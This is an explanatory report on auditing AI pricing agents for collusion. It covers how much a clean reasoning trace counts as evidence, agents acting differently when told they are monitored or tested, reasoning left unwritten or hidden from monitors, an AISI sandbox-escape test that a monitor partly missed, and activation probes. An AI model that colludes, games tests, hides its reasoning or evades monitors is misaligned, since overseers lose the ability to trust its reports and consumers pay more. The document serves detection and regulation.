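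Both cases involved cheating on tasks, not collusion, but a pricing agent could come under similar pressure if a developer tried to make it sound less anticompetitive. Words are also much easier to target than prices. In a simulation, researchers know the demand formula and can calculate the competitive price. The position paper points out that demand in real markets is unknown, so nobody can directly measure how far profits exceed the competitive level. A developer who wanted to discourage collusion might therefore penalise sentences about matching a rival, for lack of a reliable way to penalise the high price itself.

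If that happened, every firm using the model would have cleaner logs, whether or not it was colluding. The missing text wouldn't be evidence that any particular firm had concealed something, because the provider would have caused the gap before the firm used the model.

### What a clean trace is worth

A trace is clean if a reader finds nothing suspicious in it. If honest agents always produce clean traces, the likelihood ratio of a clean trace is the share of collusion that leaves no sign in the text.

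The table applies this to the figures from Google and from the peer-review simulation, assuming Google's percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took. The last column starts from a 25 percent probability of misconduct, as in the earlier examples.

| Setting | Misconduct with clean text | A clean trace favours innocence by | Probability of misconduct falls from 25% to |
|---|---|---|---|
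| Google's model, before the penalty affected its reasoning | 11.2% | 8.9 to 1 | 3.6% |
| Google's model, afterwards | 36.4% | 2.7 to 1 | 10.8% |
| Peer-review simulation | 99.1% | 1.01 to 1 | 24.8% |

On these figures, before the penalty a clean trace was good evidence that Google's model hadn't taken a shortcut, but afterwards it was much weaker evidence. In the peer-review simulation, a clean trace provided almost no evidence. These ratios don't apply directly to pricing agents, but they show how much the value of a clean trace depends on the model and the task.

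If Google's percentages are instead shares of all the tasks the model attempted, the first two ratios don't follow. An analyst would also need to know how often the model took a shortcut and admitted it.

The assumption that honest agents always look innocent is too strong for pricing, because agents with no agreement sometimes write about avoiding price wars, and a strict reader might flag them. If a reader flagged 10 percent of honest traces, then with Google's later figure, a clean trace would favour innocence by about 2.5 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1.

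Incriminating text loses less of its value as evidence than clean text does. Suppose 1 percent of honest traces look incriminating. With Google's earlier figure, 88.8 percent of misconduct would show in the text, so an incriminating trace would have a likelihood ratio of about 89. With the later figure, the ratio would be about 64. The change in training would therefore cut the weight of an incriminating trace by less than a third, compared with two-thirds for a clean one.

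Once an investigator has read a few clean traces from the same agent, further ones add little evidence of innocence, because a model that has learned not to mention its rival in one round will probably not mention it in the next. Ten clean traces that each favour innocence by 2.7 to 1 would together favour it by more than 20,000 to 1 only if they were independent.

### Agents told that someone is watching

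People are often more careful about what they write when they expect a regulator to read it. The position paper tested whether AI agents also respond to being told that they are monitored. The researchers told the small DeepSeek model that the government was monitoring its behaviour, its thoughts or both to ensure that it wasn't colluding. They added each notice to three different instructions and ran 20 markets for each combination. The table shows Δ with 95 percent confidence intervals.

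| Notice | Maximise profit | Softer prompt to cooperate | Told to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.442 ± 0.136 | 0.323 ± 0.113 | 0.611 ± 0.095 |
| Behaviour monitored | 0.278 ± 0.179 | 0.372 ± 0.190 | 0.599 ± 0.149 |
| Thoughts monitored | 0.439 ± 0.232 | 0.621 ± 0.156 | 0.525 ± 0.201 |
| Both monitored | 0.278 ± 0.148 | 0.318 ± 0.189 | 0.593 ± 0.162 |

With the plain instruction to maximise profit, Δ was almost the same when the agents believed that someone was reading their thoughts. It fell from 0.442 to 0.278 when they believed that someone was watching their behaviour, but that drop has a margin of error of about 0.22 in either direction, so the real effect could be anything from a fall of 0.39 to a slight rise. The notice about behaviour also had no clear effect with the other two instructions. These results therefore don't show that the agents cared only about what they might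 be caught doing.

If the notices had removed signs of coordination from the text, the agents' reasoning would have looked more innocent while profits stayed high. The scores from the model that judged the traces show no such change. With the plain instruction, its estimated probability of collusion was 34.3 percent without a notice and 35.0 percent with a notice about thoughts. The estimates for the other two instructions also changed by less than one percentage point. However, the same model's estimates barely changed when pricing changed greatly in the steering experiment, so it could have missed changes in the reasoning too.

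There is better evidence that agents adapt what they write for others to read, such as the public denials of secret tools in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments. Those denials could still be checked against the logs.

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. These tests were not about collusion.

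An agent might also recognise that it's being tested and price competitively only during the test. The position paper compares this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars reduced their emissions during official tests but not on the road. It warns that an agent's reasoning might not reveal that it has recognised the test. This is a serious problem for the paper's proposal to certify agents by their behaviour, because both the prices and the text could mislead a regulator. The proposal includes keeping the scenarios off the public internet and changing them often, which would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass. A model might still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as artificial, as the models in the vending-machine simulation often did.

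### Reasoning without writing it down

A model can also reach a decision without writing out its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did with maths problems. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability tracks improvements in pretraining. If that pattern holds, the ability will probably keep growing even if developers never penalise a model for what it writes.

Unwritten reasoning is more likely to conceal simple tacit collusion than an elaborate cartel. Matching a rival's last price takes almost no reasoning, and the agent can read that price in its prompt every round. Dividing customers among five firms and compensating any that fall short of their quotas would take far more work. The agents would probably have to exchange messages, and they would need notes or other stored records to track who owed what.

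Models are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this more successfully than earlier ones. They still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI observed this only when it explicitly told the models to omit something, and its report has no data on how often they do so in ordinary use.

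The traces in the position paper's pricing experiments averaged thousands of tokens, or word fragments, well short of the length at which models struggled. But each setting produced about 12,000 traces, too many for people to read, so the researchers relied on other models to score them, with only spot checks by people. Coordination can therefore be present in the text and still go unnoticed.

When reasoning is missing, an overseer has to rely more on actions, but AISI found that a monitor watching actions can also miss escapes. Its researchers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a model can do. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier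 models.

The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of rounds in which Mythos refused to try, so Mythos escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all rounds. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result is a reason not to rely on actions alone, but it isn't an estimate of how often a model would escape in normal use.

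A pricing agent can't hide its main action in the same way, because customers and rivals see its price. But the price is hard to interpret, since high, steady prices can have innocent causes. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Tacit collusion is often such a case, because the agent's reasoning may be the only direct indication of why it didn't undercut its rival.

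AISI expected some of these changes. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, described how oversight of AI was likely to erode, based on 25 expert interviews, published research and the institute's own analysis. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that some of this erosion was happening faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

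### Choosing agents with clean logs

A firm could also have clean logs because it chose an agent that produces them. None of the experiments described here tested whether firms do this, so the argument that they might is based on their incentives.

The position paper argues that firms have strong reasons to adopt technology that raises their profits, even when it harms consumers, and that firms that refuse may fall behind. It also predicts that AI suppliers would make the problem worse by competing to offer agents that reach collusive prices quickly. The paper doesn't discuss choosing agents for what they write, but antitrust law gives firms a reason to consider that too. A high price alone doesn't prove an agreement, but an incriminating document might help prove one. If two agents earn the same profit, a firm worried about lawsuits would prefer the one that writes less about rivals.

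This preference matters only if agents that charge similar prices write different things. Fish and colleagues found that changing their agents' instructions made the agents write more about price wars but hardly changed their prices. A firm comparing the notes from before and after the change would have found one set noticeably cleaner.

A firm could make such a choice with good intentions. A compliance officer might test several agents, reject any that write about keeping prices in line with a competitor's, and believe that this has reduced the risk of collusion. The screening reduces that risk only if the rejected agents also priced less competitively than the ones that passed. If what the agents write is unrelated to how they price, the officer has removed the written evidence without making collusion any less likely.

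Clean logs could become more common even if no one reads them in advance. If firms abandon agents whose logs lead to lawsuits and keep the rest, the remaining agents will tend to have clean logs. This could take years, and it would happen only if lawsuits depended heavily on what agents write.

Selection of this kind would weaken clean text as evidence even if the models' logs reflected their reasoning fairly well. Suppose a model's logs reveal coordination in most of the settings where it coordinates. A clean log from a randomly chosen setting would then be evidence of innocence. But if colluding firms use only the settings that produce clean logs, nearly all colluding firms will have clean logs, as nearly all innocent firms do, and the likelihood ratio for a clean log will be close to 1.

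Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise. A firm facing an antitrust claim may have an incentive to make its agents harder to scrutinise, since an agent's clear explanations can become evidence against the firm.

An investigator who suspects this kind of selection could ask what the firm compared when it chose the agent. Suppose the firm's test records show that two agents charged the same high prices and that staff rejected one because of what it wrote about competitors. The records would show that the firm cared about how its logs looked, but a law-abiding firm might have done the same on a lawyer's advice. The evidence of concealment would be much stronger if staff had written that the agent they kept was coordinating with a rival and that its logs wouldn't show it.

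## How to audit text together with conduct

An investigator who has both an agent's text and its prices can check each against the other. In a sensible audit, the investigator preserves the records, reads them, reruns some of the agent's decisions, tests its prices and then combines the results. The records have to be preserved first because rerunning a decision requires the inputs that produced it.

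### Preserving and reading the records

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends that systems with several agents log by default the messages between agents, with times and routing; the agents' actions, such as prices and bids; and every time an agent reads or changes its stored memory. A pricing audit also needs each version of the prompt with its author and date, the fullest available reasoning trace, the exact model version, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. To test the prices, auditors will also need the firm's sales and costs.

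| Record | Points towards independent action | Points towards coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt versions | The firm tested its wording alone | Competitors discussed or shared the wording |
| Data the agent received | Public prices only | A competitor's private prices or sales |
| Notes and traces | Reasons based on cost or demand that hold up in a rerun | A reference to a rival's promise |
| Messages | A refusal, or no contact in complete logs from both firms | An offer and an acceptance |
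| Model version and settings | A provider's update explains a sudden change in pricing | Someone changed the settings after contact with a rival |
| Prices | Close to the most profitable reply to rivals' prices | Persistently above it |

Readers should look for contact between the firms before they look for strategy. It is better to hide the prices at this stage, because readers can tell whether a note mentions a rival's promise without them, and someone who knows that prices were high may find hidden meanings in ordinary sentences. Judging whether a plan to stay at 1.80 is suspicious requires the price record and an estimate of the competitive price, so it should come later.

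It also helps to mix in traces from unrelated firms that use the same model, without telling the readers which are which. If they flag those traces as often as the suspect's, the flags are weak evidence of collusion. The rate at which they flag the unrelated firms' traces is an estimate of how often innocent agents write suspicious things, which investigators need for the likelihood ratio but usually lack.

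Auditors can then compare the causes an agent names with those visible in its prices, as Lee and Park did. The method needs complete logs, and it assumes that no unrecorded cause moves both sellers' prices. That assumption was reasonable in their simulation, where costs were fixed and demand had no hidden shocks. In a real market, a heatwave could raise two ice-cream sellers' prices within days of each other and create a false link between them. Any mismatch is therefore a reason to rerun decisions, not a finding.

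### Rerunning a price cut

To see how an agent would respond to being undercut, Tran and Yu copied the market and both agents at a chosen moment. In the copy, one seller either cut its price by 10 percent or charged whatever would earn it the most in that round. The agents then continued for up to six rounds. They measured how far the other seller's price fell in the next round for each unit of the cut. Tran and Yu counted the response as punishment if this drop was significantly greater than zero and the cut lost money overall.

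A threshold of zero is low, because a seller interested only in its next sale would also follow a price cut. Tran and Yu put that seller's response at 0.36 to 0.44 of the cut when prices are between the competitive and monopoly levels. The requirement that the cut lose money is more informative. Under the standard game's demand formula, a seller that undercut the monopoly price for one round would still gain if its rival matched 40 percent of the cut for one round and then returned to its earlier price.

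Even a sharp fall in price may not be punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the forced-cut test on Q-learning sellers, then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the other seller cut its price from 1.78 to about 1.51, then returned to its earlier price. A seller that was punishing undercutting would have no reason to respond to a price rise with a cut. The result casts doubt on the usual interpretation of Calvano and colleagues' price wars as punishment, so an audit should force price rises as well as cuts.

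Two other simulation studies show why one rerun is not enough. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), about a fifth of the runs in which undercutting was profitable still showed a pattern of punishment and recovery, but the punishment was too weak to deter undercutting. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) forced one power producer to change its bids in three scenarios. In one, the other producers punished it and then relented. In another, two reacted strongly and a third hardly reacted. In the last, the test found no support for punishment. Auditors should repeat the test in different market conditions and report each seller's response separately.

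An agent that ignores a rival's price cut, or reacts no more strongly than a competitive seller would, is probably not enforcing high prices. This is evidence against collusion in the economist's sense, but not against an agreement between managers. If an agent responds harshly only to price cuts, and harshly enough to make them unprofitable, that is good evidence of a reward-punishment scheme, though it doesn't show whether the firms agreed to one.

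The full test requires both firms' agents, their original models and inputs, and an estimate of demand to work out what each firm would have sold after a price cut that never happened. With only one firm's agent, an investigator can change the rival's last price in the prompt and record the reply, but cannot see how a price war would unfold. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the investigator can run a simulation with another model instead. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, propose such simulations as a tool for competition authorities. They ran the same market in English and Portuguese and found that the language affected the outcome, so even translating the prompt could change the result.

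### Rerunning with different notes

Fish and colleagues showed that implanting a different plan in an agent's notes slightly changes the price it sets. An auditor could apply the method to a suspicious sentence the agent wrote itself, rerunning the agent several times with the notes unchanged, several times with the sentence deleted, and several times with a neutral sentence of similar length in its place.

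The effects may be small, so detecting them can take many reruns. If prices across identical reruns have a standard deviation of 0.10, an auditor would need about 100 reruns of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of 0.04, roughly the size Fish and colleagues found.

If the price falls when the auditor deletes a sentence about retaliation, that sentence was helping to keep the price up. If the price stays the same, the agent may have ignored the sentence or drawn the same conclusion from the price history. The case for independent action is stronger if the price also responds to a change in cost. These tests matter little if the sentence records a deal with a competitor, because the deal is illegal whether or not the sentence affected the price.

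### Testing whether prices fit competition

An auditor can also test prices without running the agent at all. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, call a seller non-colluding if its prices are close to the most profitable reply to the market it faces, including its rivals' prices. They measure the distance from that ideal by what they call calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, an auditor works out how much more it would have earned by charging some other price on all the same occasions:

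regret = average of [ (p′ − c) × x(p′) − (p − c) × x(p) ], using the best replacement p′ for each price p

Here c is the unit cost and x is the quantity sold at each price, with rivals' prices held fixed. In the standard game, two sellers at the competitive price have zero regret. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.925, each earns 33.75 a round. Each could have earned about 41.2 by charging 1.66 instead, so its regret is about 7.4.

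A seller passes the test if each of its prices was a good choice in the circumstances where the seller used it. Each seller can therefore pass or fail on its own records. The test does not treat matching prices as suspicious. Hotels in a business district, for example, all face higher demand during the week, and each may raise its prices for that reason alone.

Nobody observes what a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge, so the test has sellers randomise their prices a little. If a seller charges 1.66 in 5 percent of rounds, the auditor multiplies the sales in each of those rounds by 20. On average, this gives a correct estimate of what the seller would have sold by charging 1.66 in every round. The auditor needs the prices, the sales, the probability of every possible price in each round, and a range for the seller's costs. Language models don't normally report these probabilities,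 but an auditor who has the saved inputs could estimate them by rerunning each decision many times.

Measuring regret this way takes a lot of data. For a seller that chooses among ten prices and uses each at least 2 percent of the time, the paper's formula requires about 1.7 billion rounds to measure regret to within 5 percent of the highest price with 95 percent confidence. That figure is a worst-case guarantee, and a rougher answer might need far fewer rounds. Even so, the method suits large online marketplaces much better than a firm that changes its prices once a day.

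In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) drop the requirement that sellers try every price. Where data is missing, their audit assumes the demand that makes the seller's regret as high as possible, so the seller must show that it was competing. A regulator could reasonably make passing this audit a condition of using pricing software, but a prosecutor could not treat a failure as proof of guilt, because the seller may simply have produced too little data.

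Their simulations also show that a colluding seller can pass an audit if the auditor allows for costs that are too high. In the standard game, the monopoly price of 1.925 would look perfectly competitive if the sellers' unit cost were 1.53. An auditor who knows only that the cost is between 1 and 1.60 would therefore pass two sellers charging that price. Logging the cost figure that a firm gave its agent would help prevent this.

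A seller can also fail the audit without colluding. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, and the agents charged 1.04, which was a bargain for customers. Both agents would fail because each could have earned about 5.7 more per round by charging 1.33. Hartline and his co-authors reply that firms have no good reason to use software that doesn't maximise profit. That may justify requiring sellers to pass, but an investigator should still check whether a failing seller charged too much or too little.

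If a seller fails the test by charging too much, that is evidence of high prices that competition doesn't explain. The cause could be an agreement, tacit collusion, or an agent that never discovered a better price. If the cost range is narrow, passing is good evidence that the seller was competing, but sellers that made an agreement and then ignored it would also pass.

### What automated monitors detect

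A company that runs thousands of agents can't have people read every trace, so it might use activation probes to decide which agents to audit. These classifiers had looked almost perfect in published tests, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that they mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude.

The researchers ran 2,500 simulated committee discussions in which three to eight agents talked for four rounds and then voted between two options. In some discussions, a few agents received a private instruction to steer the group towards the option that the evidence didn't support. The researchers also included agents that received the same instruction and refused it. This matters because earlier tests had compared only agents told to collude with agents that were not, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction.

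Mohsin and Rahman report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent agent. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The type of probe that Rose and colleagues published had an AUROC of 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. A probe trained with refusers among its innocent examples reached 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model read. Removing them also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the drop. With other models and a code-review task, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

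The law also distinguishes between receiving an invitation and accepting it. Braniff turned down American Airlines' proposal, but a detector that reacts to the proposal would flag both airlines. Knowing about an invitation can still matter, as it did in *Interstate Circuit* and *Eturas*, but the court then has to consider whether the recipient went along with it or distanced itself from it. An investigator who finds an offer in an agent's inputs should therefore look for the agent's reply and what it did next.

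Reading the public discussion would not have been enough to detect the collusion. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false alarm rate. However, most of the silent attempts failed, and only 19 percent of successful attempts were silent.

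Mohsin and Rahman use their findings to list controls for testing any collusion monitor. The last column gives a suggested equivalent for pricing agents.

| Control | Mistake it exposes | Equivalent for pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Score every attempt before the outcome | The monitor has seen the result | Hide the prices that followed |
| Include agents that refused the instruction | It reacts to the instruction | Include agents that rejected a rival's offer |
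| Remove the instruction and score again | It reacts to the instruction | Delete the offer from the inputs |
| Compare different choices under one prompt | It reads the prompt, not the choice | Compare sellers that accepted an offer with sellers that refused it |
| Try a baseline using message length and position | Superficial features are enough | Use only the length and number of traces |
| Measure what the best reader of the public record could find | It gets too much credit for beating text monitors | Measure how many deals appear in the messages at all |
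| Train a goal into the model, with no instruction | It works only on instructions | Fine-tune an agent to keep prices high |
| Report results at 1 and 0.1 percent false alarms | A high AUROC hides a useless alarm | Collect many logs from competitive sellers |
| Recalibrate on new wordings and tasks | The false-alarm rate doesn't carry over | Recalibrate for each market and prompt |

When the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model, so that no prompt mentioned it, the instruction-reading probe still distinguished these agents from agents with harmless training, with a score of 0.995. This could help detect a firm that tampers with an open model. But on another team's records of agents that had colluded openly without being told to, the probe did no better than guessing, while a simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89. Reading the messages is therefore the better method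 when agents discuss a deal in them.

### When few agents collude

Mohsin and Rahman looked for a signal of the decision itself. They gave agents the same instruction, told them the choice was theirs, and trained a probe to distinguish agents that joined from those that refused. The probe still scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. Its best version caught 45 percent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

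Suppose a marketplace applies a monitor with those rates to 1,000 agents, of which 20 collude. The monitor flags 9 of the colluders and misses the other 11. It also flags about 10 of the 980 innocent agents. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 45, but it raises the probability of collusion only from 2 percent to about 48 percent because so few agents collude.

That is useful for choosing 19 agents to audit, but it isn't enough to penalise any of them. The results could be worse in practice, since false-alarm rates tend to change in a new setting. When the researchers moved their instruction-reading probe between the committee and code-review tasks without resetting it, its false-alarm rate rose from 1 percent to 2.5 percent in one direction and 4 percent in the other. At 4 percent, the marketplace would flag about 39 innocent agents alongside the 9 colluders.

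### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. Two sellers' agents have charged about 1.80 for months, and an investigator wants to know whether the firms have an agreement. The investigator starts with probabilities of 10 percent for an agreement, 40 percent for tacit collusion and 50 percent for competition, separating the last two because treating both as innocent would hide the difference between them.

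The audit produces four findings. The prompt is an ordinary instruction to maximise profit. The prices fail the regret test because they are too high. The notes contain the sentence "competitor confirmed it will hold 1.80", and so does the reasoning trace. For each finding, the table shows its likelihood under each explanation, given the findings above it, and the updated probability of an agreement.

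| Finding | If there is an agreement | If tacit collusion | If competition | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 10% |
| Ordinary prompt | 80% | 98% | 98% | 8% |
| Prices fail the test | 90% | 90% | 10% | 15% |
| Notes mention a confirmation | 20% | 1% | 1% | 78% |
| Trace repeats it | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The failed price test mainly lowers the probability of competition, from 51 to 10 percent. Most of that probability goes to tacit collusion, which rises from 41 to 74 percent, because the test can't distinguish it from an agreement. The sentence in the notes favors an agreement over tacit collusion, since a seller that only watches prices has nothing to confirm. The sentence could still appear without an agreement, because models sometimes write things that never happened.

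The trace adds almost nothing because the agent read its notes before writing it. In terms of odds, the calculation is

1/9 × 0.82 × 1.98 × 20 × 1.125 ≈ 4, or 80 percent

An investigator who mistakenly treated the trace as independent evidence would use 20 again instead of 1.125 and arrive at about 99 percent, which is above the rough 90 percent standard for a criminal conviction. The auditor can check for dependence by deleting the sentence from the notes and rerunning the agent. If the new traces no longer mention a confirmation, the two texts are a single piece of evidence.

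The next step is to look for the confirmation itself. Suppose that complete logs from both firms would contain such a message in 70 percent of cases with an agreement and 1 percent of cases without one. Finding it would raise the probability of an agreement above 99 percent. Finding nothing would lower it to about 55 percent, because the agent could have made up the confirmation, though the firms could also have talked by phone. The investigator should set these figures before searching, because afterwards it is tempting to treat a missing message as a sign of careful concealment.

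### Certification before deployment

Customers may already have paid too much by the time such an audit happens. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* therefore proposes that agents pass a behavioural test before they may set prices. Each agent would compete against copies of itself and various other agents, including some known to collude and some known to compete. The certificate would apply to a fixed prompt template. Extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's internal activity would void it.

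To pass, an agent would have to price close to the competitive level as well as avoid high profits. In the paper, the small DeepSeek model charged more than a monopolist would when it was told to avoid collusion and given a definition of a cartel. Its Δ was only 0.013, so a test based on Δ alone would have passed it.

The results come from an artificial game, which could understate or overstate the risk of collusion in real markets. According to the position paper, it probably understates the risk, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make coordination easier. But real sellers also have different costs and face buyers who bargain, which make coordination harder. Critics might also call certification premature and burdensome while models are changing so quickly. The paper's argument for certification is that penalties after the event depend on observable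 violations, and that reasoning agents can collude without leaving any.

Hartline, Long and Zhang raise a more serious problem with testing in advance. A pricing agent can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test, and those it receives in use may differ from those in the test. A language model's inputs include notes that it constantly rewrites, so fixing the prompt template doesn't fix what the model reads. A certificate limited to one product, prompt and region would be more informative, but firms would have to renew it often. Certifying a model more broadly would be cheaper, but the experiments with different instructions suggest that the certificate would predict little about any particular firm's prices.

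The position paper suggests using activation probes to catch agents that behave well only during the test. These probes would need the controls that Mohsin and Rahman recommend, since a probe might detect the wording of a test without showing that the agent behaves differently because of it.

### Audits and oversight after deployment

A regulator could instead let firms use any agent but require their prices to keep passing an audit. The audit would reflect the inputs the agent actually receives, and it wouldn't require access to the model. Hartline and colleagues contrast this approach with San Francisco's ban on rent-setting algorithms, which also excludes software that would make the market more competitive. The drawbacks are that the audit needs a lot of data, depends on cost estimates, and makes customers wait for relief. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing some agents at random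 as well as those a monitor has flagged, so that an agent can't learn to behave well only when it expects scrutiny.

Oversight during operation would act sooner. In the position paper's experiment, a copy of the DeepSeek model acted as a warden that could fine the sellers. Average Δ was 0.393 with the warden and 0.442 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. In Anto and Vazquez's experiment, the most effective kind of intervention depended on the model. Idowu and colleagues cite a more successful case, in which penalizing Q-learning sellers for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion. That rule would penalize no one if every seller charged the same high price, because none would be above the average. An overseer that has an outside estimate of the competitive price would do better to compare prices with that.

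### Borrowing from human cartel enforcement

Idowu and colleagues also consider how other measures against human cartels might work for AI agents. They group these measures into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. Most of their proposals have not yet been tested on language-model agents.

Sanctions could include lowering an agent's reward, taking away its communication tools or excluding it from a marketplace. But a developer can change a banned model slightly and release it under a new name, and it may be impossible to tell which of several agents caused the coordination. Fining the firm avoids both problems if the law makes the firm responsible.

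Leniency programmes reward the first cartel member to confess. When the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. One proposal for software would guarantee the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then punished it. Agents might exploit such a scheme by taking turns to collude and report. An agent that drifted into high prices without representing them as collusion would also have nothing to confess. Offering leniency to firms seems more practical. A firm that found an incriminating exchange in its agent's logs would have a reason to hand the logs over before its competitor did.

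Market designers can try to make coordination harder from the start, for example by giving agents delayed or combined data about their rivals, as the RealPage settlement does with rents. A marketplace could also encourage sellers to use different models. But slower information also hampers honest sellers, and buyers may lose the benefit of quick price cuts.

The easiest governance measure to adapt may be the certificate in which bidders for public contracts declare that they haven't consulted their competitors. A pricing manager could sign a similar statement that the firm has checked its agent's messages and found no dealings with a rival's agent. The manager could sign honestly only if someone had read the logs. If the statement proved false, investigators would have evidence about what a person at the firm knew or chose not to check.
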